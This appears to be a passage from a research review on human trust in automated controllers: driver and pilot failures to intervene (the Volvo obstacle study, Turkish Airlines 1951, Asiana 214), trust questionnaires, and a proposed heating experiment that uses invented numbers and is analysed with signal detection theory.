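Surveys suggest that only a minority of people supervise agents closely. In *Let the Agent Do It?* (2026), 30.8% of respondents reviewed an agent's changes step by step, and how closely interviewees watched depended on the risk, the task's complexity, their trust and the time they had. *From Delegation to Action Approval* (2026) found that only 20% of developers logged or audited what their agents did. It also proposes, as a hypothesis for others to test, that people who watch the output and interrupt the agent read approval requests less closely.

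Users may not be able to report accurately how well they supervise. In a preliminary study of 12 people for *Looks Fine to Me* (2026), supervision often lapsed without the user noticing. The researchers then recorded the gaze and actions of 36 people as they worked with an agent whose output was sometimes correct, sometimes visibly failing and sometimes wrong with no outward sign. Interruption logs can't capture these hidden errors unless the user finds them.

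## Accidents and tests in which the correction never came

Device records contain little information about what happens to people who keep waiting for a controller that will never act. Someone at home gets cold and eventually fetches a fan heater, but someone in a car or an aircraft may have only seconds to react. Researchers and accident investigators have timed some of these cases closely enough to examine whether people saw the problem and waited, or failed to see it.

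### An obstacle in plain view

In *Automation Expectation Mismatch* (Victor, Tivesten and colleagues, 2018), 106 Volvo employees supervised a car that drove itself around a Swedish test track. The car followed another at up to 70 km/h and performed almost perfectly for half an hour. Then the car in front swerved around an obstacle, either a full rubbish bag or a balloon shaped like a car, and the driver had about three seconds before reaching it.

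The car braked by itself for 30 people, and only one of them steered before it did. Those who had felt no urge to step in most often said this was because they trusted the car, and their trust was justified. For the other 76, the car did nothing, and 21 of them (28%) hit the obstacle. Nearly everyone was looking at the road during the last two seconds.

These 76 people knew that they might have to act. Sixteen had read a two-page manual that made the driver responsible for safety, and five of them crashed. The other 60 had taken a half-hour class, where they learned that the car could not detect objects on the road and watched a video of what to do. Of these 60, 16 crashed. All 76 got reminders if they looked away for too long, and half of the 60 also got reminders to keep their hands on the wheel. Nine of those 30 crashed, compared with seven of the 30 who could take their hands off.

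In *Driver conflict response during supervised automation*, Pipkorn, Victor and colleagues (2021) reanalysed the 76 drives and reported that 95% of the people who crashed said afterwards that they had expected the car to act. One driver said, "I thought that the car would brake or stop, thus I did not act." Another pointed out that the car had made no errors so far, but that record came from following another car, and the drivers had not seen it deal with an obstacle. In Lee and See's terms, the drivers had learned about the process in class and then saw half an hour of good performance. Victor and colleagues suggest that trust gained from using a system may override what people learn in training.

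The 16 people with the manual had also seen the car drift into the next lane after 15 minutes. Six of them did nothing, and the car steered itself back after 8 to 18 seconds. Victor and colleagues suggest that one kind of failure may not prepare people for another, or that trust had recovered by the time they met the rubbish bag. The six who did nothing may also have seen the drift as a success, because the controller corrected it while they waited. If so, they would have become more confident under the beta formula.

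Under the waiting rule, a person must be much surer of the controller to wait when facing an obstacle than when sitting in a cold room. Turning the wheel unnecessarily does almost no harm. If a driver thinks a crash is 1,000 times as bad as that, she should wait only if she is more than 99.9% sure that the car will act. Starting from even odds, she would need to see it avoid about a thousand obstacles in a row to be that sure. In this experiment, however, the obstacle was a balloon, and some of the people who crashed said that it was a controlled test and probably not dangerous, so they may have trusted the researchers as much as the car.

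### Noticing late or acting late

Pipkorn and colleagues used video to time each driver's first sign of surprise and first attempt to steer. They divided the drivers by how much they said they had trusted the car to handle the obstacle, leaving out four people in the middle of the scale. The times are medians, in seconds before the car reached the obstacle.

| | Low trust (26 people) | High trust (46 people) |
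|---|---|---|
| First sign of surprise | 7.3 | 7.6 |
| Hands on the wheel, if not there already | 2.4 | 1.2 |
| Started to steer | 1.9 | 1.1 |
| Crashed | 0 | 21 |

Drivers showed surprise so early because they could briefly see the obstacle from a bend, about 11 seconds before reaching it. The car in front then hid it again. Drivers who trusted the car showed surprise at about the same time as those who didn't, but steered 0.8 seconds later. This is the best evidence in these studies that trust can lengthen the waiting time without lengthening the detection delay.

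Some of the drivers who crashed also seem to have noticed the obstacle late. Among the drivers with high trust, those who crashed tended to show surprise later than those who didn't, although the difference was not significant after correcting for multiple tests. Ten of the 21 people who crashed said they hadn't noticed the obstacle until the car in front moved aside. All ten had been looking towards it when it first came into view. They may have looked without taking it in, like some of the students in the Berlin experiments, or they may have forgotten noticing it.

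The link between trust and crashing is very strong, but the drivers rated their trust after the event. A driver who has just hit a rubbish bag may report that she trusted the car completely to explain why she did nothing. Pipkorn and colleagues therefore treat the link as an association, not as evidence that trust caused the crashes. The drivers also worked for the company that made the car, which may have made them more trusting than most people.

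None of the experiments included people driving by hand, so some of the 21 might have hit the obstacle even without automation. *Hazard perception in manual and hands-off Level 2 driving* describes an experiment by Navarro and colleagues that did include such drivers. (At Level 2, the car steers and controls its speed while the driver supervises.) When drivers had to avoid an obstacle, those who took over from automatic steering drove less steadily and came closer to a collision than those who had been steering all along. Trust may not be the reason, because automation also disrupts the coordination between looking and steering. A driver who has not steered for half an hour may be slower to start even if she doesn't expect the car to act.

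Crashes on public roads are harder to interpret. *Research on Takeover Safety of Intelligent Vehicles Based on Accident Scenarios* (2025) describes a crash in December 2022, in which a car using Level 2 assistance hit an engineering vehicle at a construction site on an urban expressway. It was 11 p.m., but the street lighting was good and nothing blocked the view. The car gave no warning. The paper attributes this crash and another partly to drivers relying too much on the system. But these details don't show whether the driver was waiting for the car to brake, looking at a phone or half asleep.

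### Turkish Airlines flight 1951

On 25 February 2009, a Boeing 737 from Istanbul crashed in a field 1.5 km short of a runway at Amsterdam's Schiphol airport, killing nine of the 135 people on board. The Dutch Safety Board's *Crashed during approach, Boeing 737-800, near Amsterdam Schiphol airport, 25 February 2009* (2010) reconstructs the flight from its recorders.

The aircraft had an autothrottle, which adjusts the engines' thrust, usually to hold a speed the crew has chosen. Just before touchdown, it switches to a mode that cuts thrust to idle for landing. The timing of this switch depends on an altimeter that measures height with radio signals. On this flight, the left altimeter read −8 feet while the aircraft was still about 2,000 feet up. The autothrottle used that reading and cut thrust as if the aircraft were landing. The autopilot was using the right altimeter, which was working,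 and kept the aircraft on the path to the runway by raising the nose as the speed fell.

| Time before the stall warning | Height | Speed | What was happening |
|---|---|---|---|
| About 85 seconds | 2,000 feet | 168 knots | The autothrottle cut thrust to idle and "RETARD" appeared on both pilots' displays |
| 61 seconds | 1,300 feet | 169 knots | The aircraft reached the normal path to the runway |
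| 24 seconds | 750 feet | 144 knots | The speed fell below the setpoint while the crew went through the landing checklist |
| A few seconds | Just under 500 feet | 110 knots | A third pilot, there as an observer, was telling the cabin crew to prepare for landing |
| 0 | 460 feet | 107 knots | The control columns shook to warn that the wings were about to lose lift |

Idle thrust looked right for the first minute because air traffic control had brought the aircraft in above the normal path. It had to lose both height and speed, so a working autothrottle would also have reduced thrust. The fault became apparent only when the speed fell below the setpoint of 144 knots (267 km/h). It dropped by 37 knots in 24 seconds, and at 126 knots the frame around the speed reading changed colour and began to flash.

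The first officer pushed the thrust levers forward as soon as the warning came. The captain took over the controls, and the autothrottle, which was still on, pulled the levers back to idle. The pilots set full thrust nine seconds after the warning, but by then the aircraft had stalled and was too low to recover.

The crew probably didn't notice the problem. During those 24 seconds the three pilots talked about the checklist, the landing lights and the cabin, and the observer mentioned the speed only after the warning. The Dutch Safety Board concludes that they were not monitoring the speed closely. But a pilot who saw the speed drop and assumed that the thrust would come back might also have said nothing. All three died, so nobody could ask them.

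The crew had noticed that something was wrong. The captain's display showed −8 feet, and the observer remarked on the faulty altimeter more than a minute before the stall warning. But nothing in their manuals or training explained that the autothrottle depended on that altimeter, so they had no way to tell what the fault meant.

The Board also found many causes that had little to do with trust. The crew were still going through the checklist below 1,000 feet, when the airline's rules required them to abandon the landing. The captain was also instructing the first officer, who was new to the route. Pilots' regular refresher training did not have to include recovering from a stall warning.

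Boeing had known since 2004 of two flights on which a false altimeter reading had triggered the same mode. It decided that this was not a safety problem, partly because it expected pilots to have enough warning to notice the failure and step in, but pilots were relying on the controller to hold the speed. Duvar English's *Boeing's responsibility 'buried' in safety report on fatal 2009 Turkish Airlines crash* recounts a later New York Times report on unpublished expert findings that blamed Boeing's design choices and safety assessments.

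### Asiana Airlines flight 214

On 6 July 2013, a Boeing 777 from Seoul hit a seawall just short of a runway in San Francisco, and three of its 291 passengers died. The US National Transportation Safety Board published its findings in *Crash of Asiana Airlines Flight 214*.

This autothrottle had no fault. The aircraft was too high, and the pilot flying it chose an autopilot mode that he hoped would bring it down faster. Because the aircraft was below the altitude set in the system, it began to climb instead. He switched off the autopilot and pulled the thrust levers back to idle. This put the autothrottle into a mode called HOLD, in which it leaves the levers where they are and does not control speed. None of the three pilots in the cockpit noticed the change.

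The pilot flying expected the autothrottle to hold the speed. He told investigators he thought it was "always working", according to the Christian Science Monitor's *Pilot in Asiana crash was 'very concerned' about routine landing*. WGBH's *NTSB: Too Much Technology, Too Little Training Caused Asiana Crash* (2014) reports that the airline argued this belief was reasonable and that the system should have kept the speed up after the pilot's action.

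At 500 feet, the aircraft was at its target speed of 137 knots, but it was descending at about 1,200 feet per minute instead of 700, with the engines at idle. The crew should have abandoned the landing. The speed kept falling, to 103 knots. It stayed below the target for 28 seconds, according to an account from the trade publisher Informa Markets.

A low-speed alert came about 11 seconds before impact, according to AIN's *Asiana 214*, a news report on the findings. The first mention of speed on the cockpit recording came about two seconds after the alert, according to Mendoza (2013) in *NTSB: No sign of mechanical trouble on Asiana 214*. The instructor pushed the thrust levers forward seven seconds before impact, too late for the aircraft to climb away.

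The crew seem to have been slow both to notice the problem and to respond to it. For most of the descent from 500 feet, they apparently didn't notice how slow they were. The NTSB concludes that they became aware of the low speed and height at about 200 feet, but didn't try to abandon the landing until they were below 100. At their earlier rate of descent, dropping that far would have taken at least five seconds. If they spent that time expecting the autothrottle to add power, they waited because they trusted it. But the Flight Safety Foundation lists surprise and confusion about roles among the problems in the NTSB's findings, and either could have caused the same delay. The pilot flying was a trainee on this type of aircraft and may have been leaving the decision to his instructor.

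Here too, the investigators blamed more than trust in the automation, attributing the poor monitoring to expectancy, workload and fatigue as well as reliance on automation. The NTSB's *Descent Below Visual Glidepath and Impact With Seawall, Asiana Airlines Flight 214* (2014) adds that Boeing's documents and the airline's training had described the autothrottle's modes inadequately, and that the pilot misunderstood them. The airline encouraged full use of automation, so he had little practice flying by hand. His instructor was supervising a trainee for the first time, and neither followed the standard rules for calling out mode changes.

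The crew could also have restored automatic speed control by having both flight directors off at the same time. These display guidance for the pilots, and with both off, the autothrottle would have gone back to holding 137 knots. Following an informal practice at the airline, the instructor turned them off and then one back on, but the two were never off at the same moment.

### Accident reports as evidence about trust

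These cases show that a crew can fail to intervene while a controller lets an aircraft become dangerously slow, and that drivers can fail to intervene even while looking at an obstacle. Accident reports also give the order of events to the second, which interviews and thermostat logs cannot. The report on flight 1951, for example, shows that idle thrust was harmless for a minute and then dangerous for 24 seconds.

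It is much harder to establish that trust was the cause, because nobody measured the pilots' trust before either accident. The NTSB, as quoted by Informa Markets, cited the research on complacency and judged that the Asiana crew's behaviour appeared to fit the pattern. Using the research to interpret the accident was sensible, but it means the accident can't count as independent support for that research.

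The pilot's statement that he thought the autothrottle was always working is more direct evidence. But it describes a mistaken belief about a mode, which is not quite the same as trust. Someone may have only moderate trust in a thermostat and still be sure that it is switched on. The pilots' association AOPA reported that NTSB board member Robert Sumwalt similarly said the pilot had expected the aircraft to do something it was not designed to do.

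Accident reports also can't show how often such events happen, because investigators mostly study the cases that end badly. The thermostat records had the opposite problem, since they left out people who never stepped in. For Flight 1951, the Dutch Safety Board took the unusual step of also looking for flights with similar faults. The same aircraft had the problem on each of the two days before the crash, and after the crash the Board learned of four similar cases on other flights. All six crews switched off the autothrottle, most also switched off an autopilot, and all landed safely.

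One crash in these seven flights is a poor estimate of the risk. The four later crews may have been more alert, because Boeing had sent a notice about the accident to every airline flying the 737. The seven also leave out two flights that Boeing had known about since 2004, and probably many that nobody reported. The Board found that false altimeter readings were several times more common in flight data than in pilots' reports. Among the seven, the two crews who flew before the crash hadn't reported their false readings, because the fault didn't recur on the way home and nobody could reproduce it on the ground.

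## How to measure this kind of trust

The investigators of the two air accidents had no measure of the pilots' trust, but researchers planning a study can choose from many. *Measurement of Trust in Automation* (Kohn, de Visser and colleagues, 2021) reviews 30, including questionnaires, records of behaviour and bodily signals. None of them separates the time a person takes to notice a problem from the time she then spends waiting.

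*Trust and Trustworthiness from Human-Centered Perspective in HRI* (2025), a review of research on people and robots, found that researchers most often wrote their own questions to measure trust. They did this in 26.5% of the studies, while 20.6% used a validated questionnaire, one tested to see whether it measures what it should. Scores from home-made questions are hard to compare. If trust rose by 10 points in one heating trial and 5 in another, the difference could come from the questions alone.

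### The most popular questionnaire

Jian, Bisantz and colleagues developed the best-known questionnaire for the US Air Force, in *Foundations for an Empirically Determined Scale of Trust in Automated Systems* (1998), and published it in a journal in 2000. People rate 12 statements, such as "I am confident in the system" and "The system is deceptive", from 1 (not at all) to 7 (extremely). Five of the statements express distrust. Jian and colleagues found that ratings of trust and distrust were almost perfect opposites, with correlations of about −0.95, so they treated the two as ends of one scale. Many researchers therefore reverse the distrust ratings, so that a 1 becomes a 7, and average all 12.

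Expert reviewers for the HRI Scale Database (2025), a collection of questionnaires for research on people and robots, point out that Jian and colleagues tested single words but built their final scale from statements, and that they reported no test of its validity. Gutzwiller, Chiou and colleagues (2019) found in *Positive bias in the ‘Trust in Automated Systems Survey’?* that the scale is skewed towards positive ratings. They also found that at least 100 reports had used it unaltered.

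One possible cause is that some of the distrust statements hardly apply to ordinary machines. An occupant who thinks a boiler can't deceive anyone will probably rate "The system is deceptive" at 1. Reverse scoring turns that into a 7, the highest possible trust score, even if her boiler fails every week.

Scharowski, Perrig and colleagues (2025), in *To Trust or Distrust AI*, tested the scale on 1,485 people. Each person watched a video of an automated car and a video of a chatbot. In one video the machine behaved well, and in the other it made mistakes. For the well-behaved chatbot, the trust statements averaged 4.57 and the distrust statements 2.31. Reversing the distrust ratings and averaging all 12 ratings into a single score would give about 5.04. For all four videos, the single score is 0.4 to 0.5 points higher than the average of the trust statements alone. The same people could therefore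 seem more or less trusting depending on how researchers score the scale.

Scharowski and colleagues recommend scoring trust and distrust separately. A single dimension fitted their data poorly. Two dimensions fitted better, but still not well on one of the three indices they relied on. Walker, Forster and colleagues (2023), in *Trust in automated vehicles*, suspect that the second dimension is an artefact of the wording, because people tend to respond differently to negatively worded statements whatever the subject.

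Whichever side is right, two scores are probably more useful than one for studying how people tolerate temporary bad results. A household in a peak-hour programme may be sure that the thermostat will warm the room again at nine but still suspect the electricity company's motives, and a single average would hide both the confidence and the suspicion.

The scale is less suited to following trust over weeks. Its twelve statements take too long to answer during an excursion, so researchers usually hand them out at the end of a session. A constant upward bias wouldn't affect a comparison of one person's answers in January and March, except that someone who starts at 6.5 out of 7 has almost no room to rise. Researchers often adapt questionnaires to their own machine, but *Systematic Review of the Use and Modification* (2025) warns that changing parts of a validated questionnaire can easily undo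 the validation, and Walker and colleagues advise keeping the original wording.

### Newer questionnaires

*Measuring trust in artificial intelligence* (2025) shortened the scale to three statements, which makes it easier to repeat. The statements are that the person is confident in the system, that it is reliable and that she can trust it. All three are positive, so none needs reverse scoring. In two experiments with about 180 people each, the short version distinguished trustworthy AI assistants from untrustworthy ones, and it predicted people's intention to follow the assistant's advice about as well as the full scale did. But the questions about intention, such as whether they would follow the system's recommendation, were so similar to the trust statements that a strong link is unsurprising. Participants also only read descriptions of the assistants and said what they would do, so they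 never experienced bad results from a system.

Körber's questionnaire is longer, with 19 statements. According to Kohn and colleagues, they cover reliability, familiarity, understanding, the developers' intentions and trust itself, which roughly matches Lee and See's three bases of trust. The statements in the HRI Scale Database's *Trust in Automation (TiA)* (2025) include "The system state was always clear to me" and "The developers are trustworthy". The questionnaire is too long to fill in every evening, but answers at the start, middle and end of a winter could show why an occupant's trust is growing, for example because she understands the heating better or because it has a good record.

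Most questionnaires measure general trust in a machine, but an occupant who generally trusts her heating may still doubt it on a given night. *The Mediating Effects of Emotions on Trust through Risk Perception* (2025) used a six-statement scale for trust in a particular driving situation, covering topics such as risk, performance and how the car reacted. The scale would need adapting and revalidating for heating, but it comes closest to measuring trust during a single temperature excursion.

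None of these scores shows by itself whether trust is too high. Beltrão, de Souza and colleagues (2026), in *How Much Trust is Enough?*, tried to make another trust scale easier to interpret. After seeing short videos about facial recognition or biometric payments, 938 people filled in the scale and picked one of seven phrases, from "I completely do not trust it" to "I trust it completely". The researchers matched scores to phrases, merging the seven phrases into four groups because neighbouring phrases often had similar scores. They treat complete trust as a possible sign of overtrust.

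Researchers need to record both people's trust scores and what the controller did, because more trust is not always better. An occupant whose heating has recovered 500 times out of 500 has good reason to trust it completely, while even moderate trust may be too much for someone whose boiler fails every week.

### Repeated questions and their timing

Walker and colleagues describe a study in which 15 drivers tried adaptive cruise control, which keeps a car at a safe distance from the one in front, on ten drives over two months. Their trust scores on Jian and colleagues' scale rose steeply after the first drive and levelled off after the fifth. Measuring trust only before and after the study would have shown that it grew, but not that it stopped growing halfway through.

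Researchers who ask people about their trust every evening for a month will probably have to use a single question. Kohn and colleagues note that one statement from a longer scale often predicts outcomes as well as the whole scale, but Walker and colleagues would use single questions only when there is no alternative. *Improving Human-Autonomous Vehicle Interaction in Complex Systems* (2025) also favours several questions, because people are bad at putting complex judgements like trust into words. A reasonable compromise is to ask one question each evening, taken word for word from a longer questionnaire that people fill in at the start and end of the month.

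Kohn and colleagues also describe a quicker method: people report only whether their trust has risen, fallen or stayed the same. This hardly interrupts them, but it records an evening when trust collapses the same way as one when it drops slightly.

Biswas and colleagues asked a more informative question. Before each task, people said what they would believe about the AI system after seeing it be right once, and after seeing it be wrong once. The answers show how much evidence a person's belief rests on. In the beta formula this is $n$, the number of observations the belief is worth. If her belief is $p_0$ now and would be $p_1$ after one failure, then

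$$n = \frac{p_1}{p_0 - p_1}.$$

If an occupant is 80% sure that her heating will recover, and one failure would lower that to 67%, her belief is as firm as one based on about five evenings of experience ($n \approx 5$). If the failure would lower it only to 78%, her belief is as firm as one based on 39 evenings. She would answer 80% to an ordinary trust question in both cases, so that question could miss trust that keeps getting firmer for weeks after the rating has stopped rising. However, many people find it difficult to say how a failure would change their estimate. Biswas and colleagues could estimate $n$ from the answers in only 440 of 720 cases.

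Continuous ratings capture changes within a single excursion. In the driving simulator, people used a hand lever to rate their discomfort. Holding a lever is impractical over a month, though, and someone who never presses it may be calm or may have forgotten about it.

The timing of questions about trust matters at least as much as their content. In *The more you know* (2019), by Kraus et al., drivers' trust fell after a malfunction and then recovered, which a single rating at the end of the drive would not have shown.

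Suppose a living room stays cold for 40 minutes one evening. After 10 minutes, the occupant is 80% sure it will warm up. After 35, she is only 40% sure and is on her way to fetch the fan heater when she feels the radiator getting warm. At nine o'clock, she rates her trust at 82 out of 100. By then she knows the heating recovered, which she didn't know while deciding whether to wait, and she may also remember being more confident than she was. Her neighbour, who had the same cold evening but never doubted the heating, might give the same rating.

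Kohn and colleagues warn that memory errors affect ratings given after a task. *Trust in Autonomous Human–Robot Collaboration* (2026) addresses this by interpreting its questionnaires alongside records of what people did.

### Why reliance is not trust

Whether a person overrides a controller shows whether she relied on it, but in Lee and See's model several steps separate trust from reliance. Her beliefs about the machine shape her trust, her trust shapes what she intends to do, and circumstances then affect whether she does it.

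Scharowski and colleagues conclude that a study that records only reliance does not measure trust. Kohn and colleagues are less strict and advise recording both reliance and self-rated trust. A mismatch between the two measures is useful, since someone who rates her trust as low but never touches the dial may be resigned, poor or unaware that the dial works.

Averaging behaviour also loses information. Kohn and colleagues give the example of a person who follows an automated system's advice four times out of five and gets a "trust rate" of 0.8. Someone who overrides the heating only on the first of five cold evenings would score the same as someone who overrides it only on the last, although the first person may be gaining trust and the second losing it.

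Reaction times are even harder to interpret. Researchers usually take quick acceptance of advice as a sign of trust, but they take a quick reaction to a failure as a sign that the person didn't trust the system enough to stop paying attention. Kohn and colleagues report mixed evidence for the second interpretation.

They are more positive about eye tracking, which records where people look many times a second without interrupting them. It suits tasks like driving, in which the person can watch the automation work. Over weeks at home, the closest substitute is a log of how often someone opens the heating app. The drawbacks are that people can look without taking anything in, that checking a reliable controller less often may be the best policy, and that, as Kohn and colleagues note, people with too little to do may check more. Checks are probably more useful for showing when someone could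 have noticed a problem than for measuring their trust.

Kohn and colleagues advise against using skin conductance or variation in heart rate as the main measure of trust, and would keep brain recordings mostly for research into how trust works. These bodily signals seem attractive because people can't easily fake them. Skin conductance rises when people sweat under stress, so when a car brakes late, it might rise less in a person who trusts the car. But excitement and mental effort also raise it.

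The problem is worse for the controllers that matter most here. People sweat in a hot room whether or not they trust the air conditioning, and low blood glucose can cause sweating and a racing heart. The signal would respond to the change in temperature or glucose itself, even in someone who trusted the controller completely.

### Three measures for a temporary bad result

The first thing to measure is how likely the person thinks it is that this excursion will be corrected, and by when. The occupant could answer two questions on her phone: "How likely is it that the heating will bring the room back to 21 °C without your help?" and "By what time?" Her answers correspond to $p$ and $R$ in the waiting rule. The second answer matters because, of two people who both wait 30 minutes, one may have expected to wait 40 minutes and the other only 10, so the other has waited 20 minutes longer than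 she expected.

The phone should also ask how uncomfortable she is. In Lee and See's terms, all these answers are closer to the beliefs on which trust rests than to trust itself, but they concern the same problem at the same moment as her decision to wait.

Asking the question may make her notice the cold or remind her that she could do something about it. Researchers can ask it in a randomly chosen half of the excursions and check whether people override more often in that half.

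Detection delay is the hardest of the three to measure, because telling people to report every change in temperature makes them more watchful. Researchers can instead send short surveys at random times, including many when nothing is wrong, with a neutral question such as "Has anything about the room changed?" If an occupant answers no 10 minutes into an excursion and yes at 25 minutes, she noticed it between those times. The estimate is rough for one person but good enough for comparing groups, and it also gives the start of her waiting time, the third measure.

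### A study of trust and waiting

The study proposed here uses invented numbers. Volunteers work alone in small offices three afternoons a week. The offices are normally at 21 °C and drop to 19 °C during an excursion. The researchers need about 64 people in each of two groups to have an 80% chance of detecting a difference of half a standard deviation between them. Most of the experiments on discomfort have had fewer than 64 people in total.

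1. **Starting point.** Before the first session, everyone fills in Körber's questionnaire and says how likely the heating is to recover from a cold spell, and what they would think after one failure.

2. **Building trust.** The researchers assign people at random to a heating controller that recovers reliably or one that recovers erratically. This lasts for 15 sessions over five weeks.

| | Reliable controller | Erratic controller |
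|---|---|---|
| Excursions that recover after 20 minutes | 15 | 6 |
| Excursions that staff have to end after 45 minutes | 0 | 4 |
| Sessions with no excursion | 0 | 5 |
| Total time at 19 °C | 300 minutes | 300 minutes |
| Belief in recovery afterwards, under the beta formula | 0.94 | 0.58 |

Both groups spend the same total time in the cold, so a difference in patience can't come from one group having spent longer there. Recoveries take equally long in both groups, because people who had learned to expect a faster recovery might give up sooner. Given the losses in the original waiting example, waiting required a belief of 0.75, so if people behave roughly as the rule and the formula predict, the first group should wait and the second should override the controller.

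During these five weeks the wall dial doesn't work. If it did, people who distrusted the heating would turn it, spend less time in the cold and never see whether the heating would have recovered. People can still ask staff to warm the room at any time, and the researchers record when they do.

3. **Fixing the effort of overriding.** In the sixth week the researchers connect the dial, which switches on a fan heater. It is down the corridor for everyone, and the fan heater always takes the same time to warm the room. With a dial on the desk, hardly anyone would wait, and with one three floors away, hardly anyone would override. The researchers should run a pilot to find a distance at which about half of people turn the dial.

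4. **Identical test excursions.** Everyone goes through the same two cold spells, each after an hour at 21 °C so that people's recent temperatures are the same. The room stays at 19 °C for 40 minutes, twice as long as people have learned to expect. In one test the usual controller is in charge. In the other, the researchers tell people that a controller from a different manufacturer has taken over. Half of each group starts with each controller.

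The second test separates trust from adaptation. If people in the reliable group have merely got used to the cold, they should be patient with any controller, but trust built over five weeks should apply mainly to the usual one. Suppose half the people in each group have overridden the controller by the following times.

| | Usual controller | Different controller | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
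| Reliable group | 26 minutes | 15 minutes | 11 minutes |
| Erratic group | 12 minutes | 11 minutes | 1 minute |

The reliable group waits 14 minutes longer than the erratic group with the usual controller and 4 minutes longer with the different one. The 4 minutes could come from adaptation or general patience, but the other 10 are evidence of trust in the usual controller. In Dai and colleagues' experiments, suspicion of one AI system spread to others. If trust spreads in the same way, some of the 4 minutes also come from trust, and 10 minutes is an underestimate.

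5. **Counting those who never override.** People who haven't turned the dial when the 40 minutes end stay in the analysis as still waiting, since leaving them out would repeat the missing-cases problem in the thermostat records. The researchers report what share of each group is still waiting after 10, 20, 30 and 40 minutes. They report separately on people whose survey answers suggest that they never noticed the cold.

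6. **Testing judgement.** Only then do people meet 20 more excursions, 10 that the usual controller will correct and 10 that it won't. The temperature is the same in both kinds for the first 20 minutes, but the radiator warms up only if a correction is coming. Without some clue like this, even a perfect judge could only guess. These excursions have to come last because each failure teaches people something about the controller and would spoil the comparison in step 4.

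In step 6, the researchers know what the controller would have done if the person had left it alone. Thermostat logs can't provide this, because once someone overrides the thermostat, nobody finds out whether the override was necessary.

### Scoring whether waiting was well judged

Suppose a participant waits through 90% of the excursions that the controller would have corrected and 40% of those it wouldn't. The 90% alone doesn't show that she can tell the two kinds apart, because someone who always waits would score 100%. Signal detection theory, which psychologists developed to study how people pick out faint signals from noise, provides a way to consider the two percentages together.

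In this theory, each excursion gives her an impression of how likely a recovery is, perhaps from feeling the radiator or from a hunch. Her impressions tend to be stronger when a recovery is coming, but they vary, so the impressions from excursions that recover and from those that don't form two overlapping bell curves. She waits whenever her impression is stronger than some cut-off.

Sensitivity, written $d'$, is the distance between the centres of the two curves, measured in standard deviations. To calculate it, researchers convert each percentage with the function $z$, which gives the number of standard deviations from the centre of a bell curve that corresponds to a given share:

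$$d' = z(0.9) - z(0.4) = 1.28 - (-0.25) \approx 1.5.$$

A person who can't tell the two kinds of excursion apart has a sensitivity of 0. A person with a sensitivity of 1.5 can usually tell them apart but still makes many mistakes.

Bias, $b$, is how far her cut-off lies from the midpoint between the curves:

$$b = -\tfrac{1}{2}\,[z(0.9) + z(0.4)] = -\tfrac{1}{2}\,(1.28 - 0.25) \approx -0.5.$$

The minus sign means her cut-off is on the low side, so a fairly weak impression is enough to make her wait. She leans towards waiting by half a standard deviation.

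| Waits when a correction is coming | Waits when none is coming | Sensitivity | Bias |
|---|---|---|---|
| 90% | 40% | 1.5 | −0.5 (towards waiting) |
| 78% | 22% | 1.5 | 0 |
| 60% | 10% | 1.5 | +0.5 (towards overriding) |
| 90% | 90% | 0 | −1.3 (towards waiting) |

The people in the first three rows judge the heating equally well and differ only in how willing they are to wait. When the controller is working, the person in the last row is as patient as the person in the first, but she would be just as patient if it weren't.

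Five weeks with a reliable controller should mainly change people's bias, and telling them to feel the radiator should mainly improve their sensitivity. Lee and See similarly separate calibration from "resolution", which is how precisely a person's trust distinguishes between levels of capability.

A bias towards waiting isn't necessarily a mistake. The best bias depends on the share of excursions that recover, $r$, and on the costs in the waiting rule:

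$$b_{\text{best}} = \frac{1}{d'}\,\ln\!\left(\frac{cw}{M - cR}\cdot\frac{1-r}{r}\right).$$

In the original example, $cw/(M - cR)$ was 30/10 = 3. When half of the excursions recover, as in step 6, the best bias for someone with a sensitivity of 1.5 is about +0.7, well towards overriding. If 95% recover, as they might at home, the best bias is about −1.2. With her bias of −0.5, she is too patient in the test and not patient enough at home.

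In the test, this would give her an average of 31.5 minutes of ordinary discomfort per excursion, slightly more than the 30 she would have if she overrode every time. At home she would have 22, about the same as if she always waited. Researchers should therefore compare people's bias with the best bias for the excursions they faced, and shouldn't describe every negative bias as overtrust.

The study has to measure whether participants notice each excursion, because the score is misleading if it includes excursions they missed. Suppose an unbiased participant waits through 78% of one kind of excursion and 22% of the other when she notices them, but misses a fifth of each kind. She will not override the ones she misses, so she seems to have waited through 82% and 38%. Her sensitivity then comes out as 1.2 instead of 1.5, and she seems to lean towards waiting by 0.3.

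With only 10 excursions of each kind, one person's sensitivity is also very uncertain. If the measured value is 1.5, the true value could be anywhere from about 0.2 to 2.9, so researchers should use these scores to compare groups, not to label individuals. If someone waits through all or none of the excursions of one kind, $z$ is infinite, so researchers usually add half an excursion to the number waited through and one to the total.

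### Limits on imposed discomfort

Kohn and colleagues argue that trust means little when nothing can go wrong, so the study has to make people uncomfortable. But the discomfort can be mild. The room is 2 °C too cold for at most 45 minutes, which is less than a household may experience in a peak-hour event.

Before volunteers agree to take part, the researchers should tell them how cold the room may get and for how long, but not on which days. They should exclude people whose health the cold might harm, such as those with heart or lung disease. They should pay people for attending and not for enduring the cold, or the study will partly measure how much people need the money. Anyone should be able to leave at any time and keep their pay. In the tests, leaving is a second way to override the controller, so the researchers have to record it as an override.

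The researchers can also avoid lying to people in step 4 by really installing a second manufacturer's controller and setting both to produce the same temperatures. The staged failures still involve some concealment, so the researchers should explain them afterwards. People in the reliable group need this explanation too, since they may otherwise go home trusting automatic heating more than the reliability of their own boiler justifies.

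The limit has to be much lower for medical devices. Researchers should not deliberately cause a glucose excursion, delay a correction or silence an alarm, so they can't assign half of their volunteers to a less reliable insulin pump. They can study excursions that happen anyway, by sending the user a short question when the sensor shows glucose rising and recording whether the user steps in. If glucose falls below 3.9 mmol/L, the usual threshold for low glucose, the phone should show only the alarm, because even a ten-second question could delay treatment.

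Such a study would lose some advantages of the heating experiment. People's trust would come from their own history with the pump instead of random assignment, and once a user had given herself extra insulin, nobody would know whether the pump could have managed alone. Researchers could estimate this with a computer model of her glucose, but the model would be wrong whenever she had eaten something she didn't record. They could still randomly assign something harmless, such as whether the app shows when it expects glucose to be back in range. They could also replay recorded excursions on a screen and ask users when they would step in. This would be safe, but users would have as little at stake as the operators in the simulated milk plant.
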